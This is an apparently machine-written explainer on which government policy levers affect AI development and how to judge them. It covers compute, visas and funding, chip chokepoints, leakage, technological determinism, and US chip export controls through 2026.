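# Which government policies affect AI development, and how to judge whether one is worth your effort

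## What a policy lever is and what it could change in AI

Governments affect artificial intelligence (AI) in many ways, often without meaning to. They fund research, admit or turn away foreign researchers, tax the companies that sell the results, and sometimes write laws about AI itself. A *policy lever* is a decision a government can make that might change how a technology develops. This definition deliberately includes decisions that turn out to change nothing, so the main task in judging a lever is working out whether it would have an effect.

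In *Smart Policies for Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage and Bryson (2016) similarly described policy as what societies decide, through their governments, to permit and encourage. They argued that AI policy already existed, though few people called it that. For example, government grants had supported the graduate research of Google's founders and the research that led to Siri, Apple's voice assistant. They were writing against the view, held at the time by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and others, that it was too early to regulate AI.

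A policy lever can affect how fast AI develops, the order in which its capabilities arrive, who builds them, where, and with what safeguards.

Visa rules affect the speed of AI development, because a laboratory that cannot hire the people it wants does less research. *AI Policy Levers* (Fischer, Leung and colleagues, 2021) quotes Ian Goodfellow, a leading machine-learning scientist, who counted visa restrictions among the largest bottlenecks to his collaborators' work. Prizes can affect which uses of AI come first. DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for ambitious research, ran a driverless-car contest in the 2000s that, according to Brundage and Bryson, advanced the state of the art and helped bring in large corporate investment, so self-driving probably came ahead of uses for which no agency had offered a prize. A single presidential decision can affect who builds the technology, as when President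 Trump stopped Broadcom, a chip designer then based in Singapore, from buying its American rival Qualcomm in 2018. Government pressure can also influence where companies plan to build. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC announced plans for an advanced factory in the United States in 2020 after a push from the US government. American states set safeguards through the terms on which companies may test driverless cars, including what part a human must play in the driving.

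One decision can affect several of these at once. Stricter vetting of foreign students may keep know-how from a rival state, which affects who builds AI, but it may also leave American laboratories short of staff, which affects how quickly AI is developed.

### What AI development runs on, and who supplies it

Most policy levers affect the course of AI development through its inputs. The five that matter here are compute (the processing power that trains and runs AI models), electricity, researchers, data and money. In late 2026, private companies supply most of them.

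Compute comes through a short chain of firms. In 2021 Fischer and colleagues counted Nvidia and AMD as the only sellers of advanced stand-alone graphics chips, the type used to train most large models. Only Intel, Samsung and TSMC ran the most advanced chip factories. Google and Amazon also design their own AI chips. Along with Microsoft, they own many of the data centres where *frontier developers*, the companies that train the most capable models of their time, rent capacity. Electricity comes from utilities and, increasingly, from plants that data-centre owners build or contract for.

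Universities train the researchers whom companies hire, and many of these researchers come from abroad. In a 2019 survey that Fischer and colleagues cite, nearly 70 percent of top AI researchers based in the United States considered visa and immigration problems serious for the country's AI research. Developers get data from the public web, publishers who sell licences, users, and contractors paid to write and grade examples. Privacy law limits what developers may take from all these sources, which is why Brundage and Bryson often count it as AI policy.

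That leaves money. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026 (Tom's Hardware, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, 2026). That is four times the $181.4 billion the president requested for all federal research in fiscal 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding*, 2026).

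Neither figure is for AI alone. The companies also buy warehouses and ordinary servers, and the federal total includes medicine and weapons. A narrower number for the public side comes from ExecutiveGov, a trade outlet, which reported an earlier federal request of $3.1 billion for AI research, $1.9 billion of it for work whose main subject is AI. Even if only half of the companies' capital spending goes to AI, it exceeds that request more than a hundredfold. (The comparison sets buildings and chips against research grants, so it is rough.)

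The federal share of American research and development funding fell from 65 percent in 1960 to 24 percent in 2016, according to Fischer and colleagues. A government that pays for most research can steer a technology by choosing what to fund, but as its share shrinks, it has to rely more on rules about what is allowed and on measures that change prices. Federal grants still matter a lot for basic research and for training graduate students, where Brundage and Bryson thought them critical.

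### Direct, indirect and AI-relevant policy

Brundage and Bryson sorted existing policies into three groups. *Direct AI policy* specifically governs AI-based technologies. *Indirect AI policy* is nominally about something else, or about technology in general, but still affects AI development. *AI-relevant policy* is policy that officials would handle better if they knew where AI was heading, though it neither targets AI nor affects it much. For example, AI mainly affects city planning rather than the other way around, so someone who wants to change AI can usually ignore city planning.

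| Policy | Group | Connection to AI |
|---|---|---|
| State rules for testing driverless cars | Direct | Set conditions for one AI product |
| Pentagon policy on autonomous weapons | Direct | Limits what the military may field |
| Federal grants for AI research | Direct | Pay for methods and for students |
| The June 2026 export order on two Claude models | Direct | Cut off access to named models |
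| Patent law | Indirect | Affects which AI products pay, and who may use them |
| Caps on H-1B work visas | Indirect | Limit the supply of researchers |
| Tax credits for research | Indirect | Lower the cost of company research |
| Liability law | Indirect | Affects where companies develop and try out AI |
| City transport planning | AI-relevant | Driverless vehicles may change what public transport costs |
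| Rules on electronic medical records | AI-relevant | Officials need to know what AI could do in health care |
| Minimum wages | Hard to place | Change the return on automation |
| School computing | Hard to place | Trains future developers; also needs forecasts of AI |

The visa caps and the export order do not appear in the 2016 article; they stand where its definitions put them.

Brundage and Bryson called minimum wages indirect AI policy. When labour costs more, companies have more reason to invest in automation, including AI-based robots. But this directly affects the *use* of AI. To affect AI's trajectory, a restaurant's decision to buy an ordering system has to raise the seller's revenue, and some of that revenue has to reach a research budget. The effect probably shrinks at each step. A legislator who sets wages also needs to know which jobs AI may soon do, and by that test the policy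 is merely AI-relevant.

School computing belongs to both groups for a different reason, which the article points out. Computer science lessons add to the supply of AI developers, and what schools should teach depends on what AI will be able to do by the time pupils look for work. The problem is delay, since a pupil who starts at fourteen will not join a research team for most of a decade.

The scheme sorts policies by their aim, which is a poor guide to the size of their effect. For example, a state's driverless-car law is direct AI policy but doesn't affect the training of language models, while an indirect policy such as a visa cap affects every American laboratory that recruits abroad.

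### An inventory of American tools

Fischer and colleagues, who worked at Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, took a narrower subject: what the US government could do to AI for reasons of national security, mostly under laws it already had. They described ten tools, in order of how likely they thought the government was to use each. Federal research funding headed the list, followed by restrictions on foreign investment, export controls, stricter visa vetting and wider visa routes. Then came secrecy orders on patents, voluntary screening of papers before publication, the Defense Production Act and antitrust enforcement. At the bottom was the "born secret" doctrine, a rule from the early nuclear age that classifies information on a subject from the moment anyone produces it. (A reader who moves between the two works should watch the word "direct". Fischer and colleagues apply it to visa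 rules, because these constrain American firms.)

Several of the tools rest on laws with origins in the Cold War:

- Export controls draw on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Commerce Department decides which goods, software and technical data need a licence to leave the country, and it treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export too, a "deemed export".
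- The review of foreign investment rests on section 721 of the Defense Production Act, which lets the president block a purchase. A 2018 law extended the review to some minority stakes in companies with critical technology.
- The Defense Production Act itself dates from 1950. It lets the president require companies to accept and prioritise contracts for national defence.
- Secrecy orders come from the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, under which the Patent Office can keep an application from publication for a year at a time. The count of such orders stood at 5,915 in 2020.

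By 2021 the government was already applying the first four tools on the list to AI to some degree. Export controls have expanded the most since then. Fischer and colleagues described the controls on graphics chips as minimal, but the government began imposing strict rules on AI chips in 2022 and applied the same authority to AI models in June 2026.

On 12 June Anthropic announced that the US government had ordered it to suspend access to its models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes this as the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model. Anthropic switched both models off for everybody instead of trying to sort its customers by nationality. The government was concerned about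 a possible "jailbreak", a way around the safeguards that limit what a model will do. In a statement included in The Tech Portal's *US Govt asks Anthropic to cut access for its latest Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic called the flaw narrow and no reason to recall a product. The Commerce Department then lifted the controls, and access began to return on 1 July, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

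Fischer and colleagues found it difficult to imagine why or how the government would use the Defense Production Act's main powers on AI software. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 relied on the act to make developers of the largest models report on their training and safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that in February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed using the act to compel Anthropic to provide its technology, during a dispute over the company's refusal to allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

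Days later, Hegseth instead designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a step outside the ten tools. Fischer and colleagues had discussed defence procurement under research funding, as a way for the Pentagon to get particular AI systems developed by setting requirements in its contracts. The designation rested on a procurement statute, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, and required military contractors to cut commercial ties with the company, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*. A federal judge in California ruled the designation illegal on 27 August. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation under a 2018 procurement law, so the Pentagon may keep excluding Claude from its systems and contract work, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain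 Risk Designation*.

Of the other tools, secrecy orders on AI patents may exist without outsiders knowing, and the born-secret doctrine is not publicly known to have been applied to AI. I think the ranking has held up fairly well, given that it made use of the rarer tools conditional on a rise in national-security concern. Its weakness is that it covers only existing federal powers, which leaves out new statutes, state AI laws and permits for power lines.

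### Four questions to ask of a lever

Whether a policy lever is worth a year of work depends on the answers to four questions, and a bad enough answer to any one of them can rule it out. The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models is a convenient example to apply them to.

*Does the lever change AI?* The order took two models away from their users for less than three weeks. That probably didn't slow training much, but it showed every developer that the government might stop a model after release. The order may also have been less effective because, according to Anthropic, other public models could find the same software flaws.

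*Is the change good?* The answer is the policy's *sign*, and it depends on the values of whoever is judging. Someone who wants AI slowed may welcome a power to recall models. Someone who wants it sped up will see a new risk for investors, and someone who cares most about safeguards will want to know whether the jailbreak was serious. CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, finds the same tension inside government, where three aims compete: driving innovation, impeding adversaries and deploying technology safely.

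*Can one person affect it?* By Anthropic's account, the government had learned of one potential jailbreak. If that prompted the order, whoever reported the jailbreak had a lot of influence, and almost no one else had any. In November 2018, by contrast, the Commerce Department invited comments on export controls for emerging technologies, including AI, and received 245. Many were critical, and in February 2019 a White House official said the final list would be much shorter than the one proposed. Fischer and colleagues, who describe this, do not show that any single comment made a difference.

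*Would the change have come anyway, or will it soon be undone?* Campaigning for a rule adds little if officials were about to adopt it anyway or if it is soon reversed, however good the rule is. Someone who had worked for years to bring about the June order would have seen it last only nineteen days.

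## The argument that only a few levers matter

A lever that changes nothing about AI isn't worth any effort, however good its aims. A common argument holds that most policies are levers of this kind. People rarely set it out in full, but it goes roughly like this:

- The path a technology takes depends on a few particular inputs, such as compute or researchers.
- Most policies do not touch the *binding input*, the one whose shortage currently limits progress.
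- When a policy does touch it, the activity moves to another country or developers find a substitute.
- So most policies leave the technology's path unchanged.

Anyone who accepts this argument should ignore patent reform, research budgets and most of what legislatures do about AI, and look for the few scarce, hard-to-replace inputs that a government can control.

One problem with the argument is that governments can change a technology without touching its inputs. The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models took away customers, but no chips, electricity or staff. Such an order may affect the inputs later, since a developer that expects to lose sales will find it harder to raise money for the next model. But its immediate effect is to limit what a company may do, which a list of inputs doesn't cover.

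The claim that most policies miss the binding input is more plausible, since most legislators weren't thinking about AI when they passed them. But using this claim requires knowing which input is binding. That depends on what kind of AI developers end up building, which people have found hard to predict.

### Gwern's case for chip plants

In *Slowing Moore's Law*, written mostly in 2012 and expanded since, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern looked for the point at which a government would have the most leverage over AI. Moore's law is the decades-old trend for chips to become steadily more powerful for their price. Gwern considered whether governments could slow that trend and how doing so would affect AI.

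He compared two routes to a machine with human-level intelligence. The first, *whole brain emulation*, means scanning a human brain in enough detail for a computer to run a copy of it. The second is writing an artificial general intelligence from scratch.

Brain emulation looked to most people like fairly straightforward engineering, limited mainly by hardware. The estimates Gwern cited ran from 10^18 to 10^43 operations per second, depending on how much of the brain's detail the copy has to include. On the trend of the time, a supercomputer would reach the low figure by 2019 and the high one by 2111. AI written from scratch might need just as much computing power, or far less if researchers found methods more efficient than the ones evolution built into brains. Its main constraint might therefore be insight rather than hardware.

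Slowing hardware therefore makes emulation less likely to arrive before AI from scratch, while slowing research on software and mathematics has the opposite effect. Slowing both may delay both without changing which arrives first. Gwern did not claim that governments *should* do any of this. He called the desirability of emulation contentious and warned that more expensive computing would slow economic growth, which leads to more deaths in poor countries.

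Gwern thought a government that wanted to slow hardware progress should start with the chip plants. He reasoned that in a widely distributed network, such as the physical internet, a regulator has to control a large fraction of the nodes to have much effect. In the chip industry, by contrast, many skills, tools and materials go into a small number of plants, which supply chips to every field that uses computers. That makes the plants a *chokepoint*, a stage of supply controlled by so few firms or states that a rule there reaches most users.

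Gwern had good evidence that chip manufacturing was concentrated in a few companies. Fewer than 14 made most of the world's chips. Twenty manufacturers could make chips at 130 nanometres, already an old generation, but only five could make the more advanced chips at 20 to 22 nanometres. Cost explains much of this. By his figures, a leading plant cost about $1.5 billion in 1998 and $5 billion in 2010. TSMC was preparing one at more than $26 billion, which is comparable to the $25 to 30 billion, in 2012 dollars, spent on the whole Manhattan Project.

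This part of the essay has held up well, since by 2021 Fischer and colleagues counted only three firms with the most advanced chip plants. The essay was less accurate about AI. Frontier developers do write their systems from scratch rather than copying a brain, but they train them with enormous amounts of compute. (Gwern partly expected this, predicting in a footnote that real AI would blend the two approaches and giving a vast neural network as an example.) Restricting chips therefore slows the approach he expected it to favour. Someone who spent the 2010s campaigning for such a restriction, hoping that AI from scratch would beat emulation, would have chosen an effective policy that worked against their goal.

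### When activity moves or finds a substitute

*Leakage* is the share of a policy's effect that is lost because people move the activity, replace it or evade the rule. The few-levers argument holds only if leakage is nearly total for most policies that affect a binding input.

Freitas-Groff (2017), in *Some Answers about Policy Outreach on Artificial Intelligence*, described the usual worry that industries tend to leave heavily regulated countries for others, so regulation could constrain ethical developers and leave AI to bad actors. He thought that most regulation is worth passing despite this. But he found it plausible that AI was an exception at the time, partly because nobody yet knew how to program AI to be safe, so there was little a regulation could require.

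This is a reason to be careful with regulation, but it doesn't show that regulation leaves AI's path unchanged. Suppose a strict law drives half of a country's AI researchers abroad, where they carry on at the same pace. Different companies now build the technology, in another country and perhaps with weaker safeguards. Those changes alter AI's path even though development is no slower, and they may matter more than speed to someone who cares mostly about safeguards.

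How much activity moves to escape regulation depends on how hard it is to move. Gwern considered the objection that regulated chip makers would scatter into many small plants beyond a regulator's reach. He answered that the industry is concentrated for strong economic reasons. Manufacturers make a product better and at lower cost the more of it they have made, a pattern that Nagy and colleagues, whom he cites, found in about sixty fields. A company that split its production among small plants would lose much of this advantage and its chips would cost more, so scattering would itself slow progress.

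Secret chip production looks just as unlikely. Drug makers can hide because their methods are simple, mostly about a century old, and work on a small scale, but a single chip plant may draw 60 megawatts of electricity and need clean rooms a quarter of a mile long. Gwern drew a similar lesson from nuclear weapons, which many people early in the nuclear age thought would inevitably spread. He counted only eight nuclear powers 67 years after Hiroshima, and noted that newcomers' bombs were crude compared with American and Russian designs. States apparently find it much easier to hold back the frontier of a technology than its older, simpler forms.

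Gwern recognised that China was the weak point in this argument. A designer of China's Loongson processors projected parity with Intel in about 2031. If that happened, a rule that bound only American allies would not cover a large producer. Gwern thought China was very unlikely to join an agreement to slow chips, because its government depends so much on economic growth and has so little trust in international agreements. Anthony Berglas had proposed a worldwide moratorium on faster computers before Gwern wrote, but later decided that restricting hardware could not prevent AI.

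A 1993 accident suggests that the existence of a substitute doesn't prevent disruption, since buyers may start hoarding before the substitute arrives. That July, a fire at a Japanese chemical factory cut off most of the world's supply of a resin used to package memory chips. Manufacturers identified plenty of alternatives within a week, but the open-market price of memory still rose from $39 to $89 a megabyte in four weeks, and the shortage lasted until the end of 1995. Gwern quotes an industry analyst who attributed the shortage's length to other causes but thought the fire had made a mild shortage severe.

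The floods in Thailand in October 2011 had a longer effect. They hit the centre of a region with a quarter of the world's hard-drive manufacturing capacity. Until then, the price of storage had halved about every twelve months. Gwern used dated predictions to test the argument that prices should return to the old trend once the factories reopened, because research had continued as usual. He allowed for the setback and assumed that prices would resume falling at the old rate, without any catching up. He predicted that a dollar would buy 79 gigabytes by August 2014, but it bought only 33. Backblaze, a company that stores data for others, took two years to get back to its pre-flood cost per gigabyte.

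The flooding was only part of the cause. Mergers in the same years reduced the industry to three manufacturers, which weakened competition, and buyers were switching from desktop computers to tablets. Both accidents also cut supply worldwide, whereas an export rule or a national licence leaves foreign producers free to expand. The accidents are therefore better evidence that specialised inputs are slow to replace than that production won't move abroad when one country restricts it. The measured effects of chip controls are more direct evidence on whether production moves.

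### What people expected in 2013

In 2013, people who were worried about advanced AI discussed online whether any policy was worth lobbying for. Their arguments are useful now because many were predictions, and enough time has passed to check some.

The person who opened the discussion thought there was little to lobby for yet because human-level AI seemed a long way off. But he expected the US government to become very important later. He thought large organisations would have a much better chance of building advanced AI than small ones, and that large projects would be hard to hide from a determined government. If officials became convinced that a project was dangerous, he expected them to cite national security and shut it down. He thought this might fail if big companies lobbied against it or moved their AI work to Europe or South Korea.

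One participant replied that governments could not prevent secret AI research, because anyone reasonably bright can write software with an ordinary PC and an internet connection, and the equipment keeps getting cheaper. A Commodore 64 with a disk drive and disks had cost about $2,200 in today's money, while a child could now learn to program on a $35 Raspberry Pi with a $5 memory card. Another participant objected that some software needs a large team, and that a secret becomes harder to keep with every person who knows it.

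A different reply was that politics would be unrecognisable by the time it mattered. Planning today's policy for advanced AI was like asking ancient Rome to plan for nuclear weapons, and there might not even be a US government by then. Others in the same circles expected legislatures to have about as much effect on AI as the record industry had on file-sharing when it sued Napster. (The lawsuit did close Napster, and people shared files elsewhere, which is leakage in its plainest form.)

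Events have weakened the PC argument. A person at home can run and adapt smaller models, and can come up with good ideas, but training a frontier model takes large data centres, which are difficult to build in secret. The claim about unrecognisable politics has also held up poorly so far. The US government used export powers dating from 2018 against Anthropic's models and considered using a 1950 act against the company. The forecast that officials would invoke national security was right, although they were worried about a jailbreak rather than a project to build something more powerful.

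The Rome comparison is a poor reason to ignore policy now, because the relevant companies and legal powers already exist. It may still be right about systems much more capable than today's.

A policy can work against its own purpose. In one smaller exchange, a participant suggested restricting high-speed trading programs, which some people saw as a likely source of dangerous AI. Another answered that a program with a millisecond to decide has no time to run anything clever, and that if the law slowed trading down, traders would stop competing on speed and invest in more intelligent software. Developers would then substitute more AI research, so the policy would push AI development in a direction its supporters didn't want.

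### Whether technologies arrive whatever governments do

Some people make the much broader claim that a technology will arrive whatever governments do. If that's true, looking for the binding input is a waste of time.

The most careful version of this idea is Bostrom's technological completion conjecture, from *The Future of Humanity* (2009). He proposed that as long as scientific and technological work does not effectively stop, humanity will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". Research funding can bring some capabilities sooner than others, but in his view neglected ones will arrive too, either by a roundabout route or because general progress eventually makes them easy to develop with very little effort.

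Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, pointed out that the conjecture could be false. Some technology might be physically possible but too difficult for any amount of effort to produce. Or people might never develop a technology they could have developed, even if science continued. He accepted that readers could find the conjecture plausible without thinking it strictly true.

The conjecture gives very little support to the few-levers argument, because it is only about where technology ends up, and policy levers affect how it gets there. In the same paper, Bostrom compares prediction to following a traveller. It may be impossible to say where she will be after an hour but easy to say that she will have reached her destination after five. He accepts that funding can change when a capability arrives, and that the consequences may depend on the order in which technologies arrive and on the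 laws and institutions that people have by then. He also allows that if history ran again, the Industrial Revolution might happen at another time, or not at all. Someone who fully accepts the conjecture can still think it worthwhile to delay a capability by ten years, or to put a safeguard in place before it arrives.

This argument belongs to a wider family of claims called *technological determinism*. Critics use the term more than supporters do, and it covers several different ideas. One is that technology shapes society more than most people notice, which doesn't imply that policy is ineffective. Another is that technology develops by its own logic, so nobody's choices change its course much. This second idea is more believable on a large scale than on a small one. A single ministry or company can plainly change what its engineers work on this year. But over decades and across many countries,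 competition narrows the choice, because a state that rejects a decisive weapon or a firm that rejects a cheaper process loses ground to rivals that adopt it.

The more military and commercial advantage AI confers, the more determinism should worry a campaigner. Rules that put a country at little disadvantage can survive competitive pressure, but rules that leave it visibly behind its rivals are more likely to be evaded or short-lived.

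The belief that a technology is inevitable also has political effects. Dotson (2015) writes that scholars of science and technology have long recognised an antidemocratic slant in technological determinism, and he extends their criticism to "permissionless innovation", a slogan for the view that inventors should not have to ask permission before they build. If voters think a technology is coming anyway, they have no reason to ask their government to decide on it, which can make the technology more likely to arrive.

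In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022), of the research group AI Impacts, answered the inevitability claim by arguing that societies regularly hold back valuable technologies out of concern for safety or ethics. She wrote that US regulators prohibited human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the infection killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Nuclear power, genetically modified food, geoengineering and human cloning have all advanced more slowly than they could have.

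Her best example for AI is genetic modification of humans. It might give a country an advantage over others, but countries have barely pursued it, even without an explicit agreement. A researcher in China who edited babies' genes went to prison. The competitive pressure is probably weaker than in AI, though, because a government would have to wait twenty years for smarter citizens to grow up, whereas a company can sell access to an AI model as soon as training ends.

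Grace presented her list as a guess at which technologies were valuable. Because it includes only technologies that societies held back, it can't show how often such attempts fail. Historians probably miss many cases of restraint, though, because technologies that nobody built leave few records. Most of her examples are delays, which are consistent with Bostrom's conjecture but count against the stronger claim that governments can't even change the timing.

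She also used penicillin to show that economic forces can be surprisingly weak. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but no one made a serious attempt to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial infections were killing about 300,000 Americans a year and nobody was trying to stop the research. A small grant in 1930 might have brought the drug forward by years. The example applies poorly to AI today, which already has hundreds of billions of dollars behind it. It is more relevant to neglected areas of the field, where a modest programme could still provide most of the funding.

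### Putting numbers on a lever

Grace suspected people of a habit that the few-levers argument encourages. They treat every force that isn't zero as if it were unlimited, so a regulation that misses some projects becomes worthless, and a delay that can't last forever becomes no delay at all. A rough calculation is a good protection against this. It needs three numbers:

- *c*, the share by which a policy would cut an input if nobody reacted;
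- *k*, the leakage, from 0 (none) to 1 (the whole effect disappears);
- *a*, the *elasticity*, which says how strongly progress responds to the input. With *a* = 0.5, a 1 percent cut in the input slows progress by about half a percent.

After leakage, the real cut is c(1 − k), so the input falls to 1 − c(1 − k) of what it was. If all other inputs stay the same, then

**new rate of progress = old rate × (1 − c(1 − k))^a**

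If a policy cuts compute by 30 percent but 40 percent of that cut is lost to leakage, the real cut is 0.3 × 0.6, or 18 percent. If the elasticity of progress with respect to compute is 0.5, progress slows to the square root of 0.82, or about 0.906, of its original speed, which is about 9 percent slower. A milestone that was five years away would arrive roughly six months late if the policy lasted the whole time.

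Suppose a government halves a grant budget that makes up 1 percent of all AI funding, which cuts total funding by 0.5 percent. With the same elasticity and no leakage, progress slows by about 0.25 percent, and the same milestone comes less than five days late. On these assumptions, the compute policy has nearly forty times the effect. This kind of comparison is the most persuasive form of the few-levers argument.

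The elasticity and the leakage in these examples are assumptions, and the result is sensitive to both. The compute policy slows progress by 16 percent with no leakage, but by 3 percent with 80 percent leakage. Leakage also tends to grow over time as producers elsewhere build new plants, so an estimate of the policy's effect in the first year may be too high for the tenth.

The formula also assumes that other inputs can partly stand in for the missing one. With less compute, for example, researchers might look for more efficient ways to train models. Whether they can do this well enough is uncertain, so it's worth seeing how much depends on it. Suppose that progress depends equally on compute and researchers, that the number of researchers stays the same, and that *x* is the fraction of compute left after leakage:

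| How well researchers can replace compute | Progress, as a fraction of the old rate | 18% less compute | 90% less compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly | (1 + x) / 2 | 9% slower | 45% slower |
| Partly, as in the formula above | √x | 9% slower | 68% slower |
| Poorly | 2x / (1 + x) | 10% slower | 82% slower |
| Not at all, with just enough compute at the start | x | 18% slower | 90% slower |
| Not at all, with 25% more compute than researchers can use | 1.25x, but never above 1 | No change | 88% slower |

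A modest cut in compute slows progress by about the same amount whether researchers can replace compute perfectly or poorly. The effect differs only if they can't replace it at all, and then it depends on which input limits progress. An 18 percent cut slows progress by the full 18 percent if compute is the limit, but has no effect if researchers are the limit and some compute is idle. For a deep cut, how well researchers can replace compute matters a lot.

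A policy that restricts an input that isn't binding today can still slow progress if it cuts that input enough to make it binding. In the last row, the government can remove a fifth of the compute before compute becomes the binding input, and every further cut slows progress. With 40 percent leakage, it would have to aim for a cut of a third to reach that point.

If the inputs to AI development can't replace one another, the argument that only a few levers matter is stronger for people who want to speed AI up than for people who want to slow it down. Adding more of a plentiful input achieves nothing, so people who want faster progress have to find the scarce one, while people who want slower progress can choose any essential input that a government can cut deeply enough.

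The grant example treated a dollar of grants as interchangeable with a dollar of company money, but universities use grants to train researchers. Suppose grants pay for 40 percent of that training. If they were halved and nobody made up the difference, there would be 20 percent fewer new researchers. If researchers were also the input limiting progress, progress would eventually be 20 percent slower instead of 0.25 percent. This would take decades, since the smaller classes would first have to replace the existing workforce.

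For someone who mainly wants AI to be safer, the relevant denominator is total funding for AI safety research, not for all AI. If the halved budget had paid for a fifth of the world's safety research, that research would lose a tenth of its funding and, at an elasticity of 0.5, slow by about 5 percent, while AI as a whole would progress at almost the same rate as before.

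## Chips, electricity and building sites

The few-levers argument is strongest for compute, because advanced AI chips pass through several chokepoints before reaching a developer. A chokepoint is most useful to a government if officials can tell the companies there what to do and buyers would need years to replace them.

The supply chain starts with lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon wafers. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines used for the most advanced chips. It sells them to the few plants that make those chips, mainly TSMC's. The finished chips go to data centres, which can be built almost anywhere with land, cooling and enough electricity. A government therefore has the most control at the start of the chain, where it deals with one company, and the least at the end, where data centres have thousands of possible sites.

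The United States can reach ASML and TSMC, although both are foreign, because it claims authority over goods that foreigners make with American technology. It extended that claim in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024), a rule on chips and chipmaking equipment. (The bureau, or BIS, is the Commerce Department office in charge of export controls.)

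Export controls weaken once a chip has left the factory. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that they assume officials can check who uses a chip after its sale, notice when it goes to China through a third country, and stop barred companies from renting equivalent computing power. The controls don't give officials any of these abilities.

### Chip controls from 2022 to 2026

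In October 2022 the US government began restricting sales to China of chips above a performance limit and the equipment to make them. Nvidia designed a slower chip, the H800, to fit under the limit. The Bureau of Industry and Security tightened the rules in October 2023, and Nvidia responded with the H20, an even slower chip.

The Biden administration's last step was the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which required licences worldwide and set allocations for individual countries. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, as Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* describes.

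The new administration then changed its mind about particular chips. It stopped H20 sales to China in April 2025, said in July that they could resume, and in August arranged to take 15 percent of the revenue. (Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026) reports the 15 percent share but wrongly attaches it to the more powerful H200.) In December it agreed to allow H200 sales in return for 25 percent. Under a January 2026 rule, BIS began judging applications to export H200-class chips case by case instead of presuming that it should refuse them. Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) lists the conditions, which included testing in the United States before export and proof that American buyers had enough supply.

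By 11 May the government had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Nvidia has since said it halted H200 shipments to China.

Congress has tried to limit the president's discretion. Its first attempt, the GAIN AI Act, would have given American companies priority in buying AI chips, but in late 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, got it removed from the annual defence bill. In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved another bill, the AI Overwatch Act, by 42 votes to 2, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). The push gained momentum in November after a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive and Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company accused of helping to supply China with restricted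 chips.

According to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed agreed in early December to put three chip measures into the defence bill. The bill still had to pass, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

- The AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of chips at the level of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, one step above the H200, for at least 18 months. (An earlier draft that Lau and colleagues describe made the ban on the most advanced chips permanent.) It also aims to stop Chinese companies from using such chips remotely.
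- The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad.
- The Match Act would further restrict the equipment that ASML, Japan's Tokyo Electron and others sell to China. US officials would negotiate with allies first and then apply the controls to foreign companies directly. Lawmakers softened a ban on servicing machines already in China, so companies would need permission instead.

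### How much compute China has

Analysts usually measure compute in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the processing power of an Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, used chip purchases to estimate how much compute Chinese companies own. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* tried to count all the compute those companies can use, including chips they rent abroad.

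| What the estimate counts | China's share of world AI compute | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips bought by Chinese companies, without smuggled ones, at the end of 2025 | Just over 5% | Epoch AI |
| Chips smuggled by the end of 2025 | About 3% | Epoch AI |
| Domestic, legally imported, smuggled and rented chips together | About an eighth | ChinaTalk |

The smuggling figure is the least certain. Epoch AI's median estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The range is wide because much smuggling goes undetected and some chips reported missing may never have reached China. At the top of the range, smuggled chips would make up most of China's AI compute. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* separately reports trade data consistent with more than $3 billion of chips smuggled through Malaysia alone.

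Renting chips was easier because it appeared to be legal. The October 2023 rules barred exports to third countries "for" a company headquartered in China, but did not expressly cover selling such a company computing time. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that data centres opened in Southeast Asia to serve Chinese customers. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, recorded as the Diffusion Rule came out, the analyst Dylan Patel named ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent, as a top customer of Oracle, Google and several other cloud companies.

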